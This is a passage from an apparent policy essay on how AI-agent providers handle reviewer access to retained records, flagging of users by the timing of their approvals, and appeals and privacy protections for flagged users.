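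Anthropic already allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read the business content it keeps under its 30-day rule, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Such a log discourages snooping but does not show whether a reviewer had a good reason to look. A provider could require reviewers to give a written reason before they look, and initially show them only the agent's question, the user's answer and the action that followed. Systems that share records between companies would need similar controls. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend investing in privacy-preserving technology to support their proposed agent identifiers.

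Providers should also tell users that they analyse the timing of approvals, although they need not publish the exact threshold that triggers a review. Users who are flagged need a chance to respond. Under its rules for the Azure OpenAI service in 2025, Microsoft would email customers when it confirmed abuse and usually let them explain or fix the problem before it suspended access, except in severe or repeated cases. The reversals of Anthropic's bans described earlier are a reason to offer appeals too.

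Appealing a flag can further reduce a user's privacy. A programmer flagged for working at 3 a.m. might feel they had to disclose an illness, a divorce or a second job to explain it. The provider should ask for evidence that the work was authorised, such as confirmation from the system's owner, rather than make users account for their hours.
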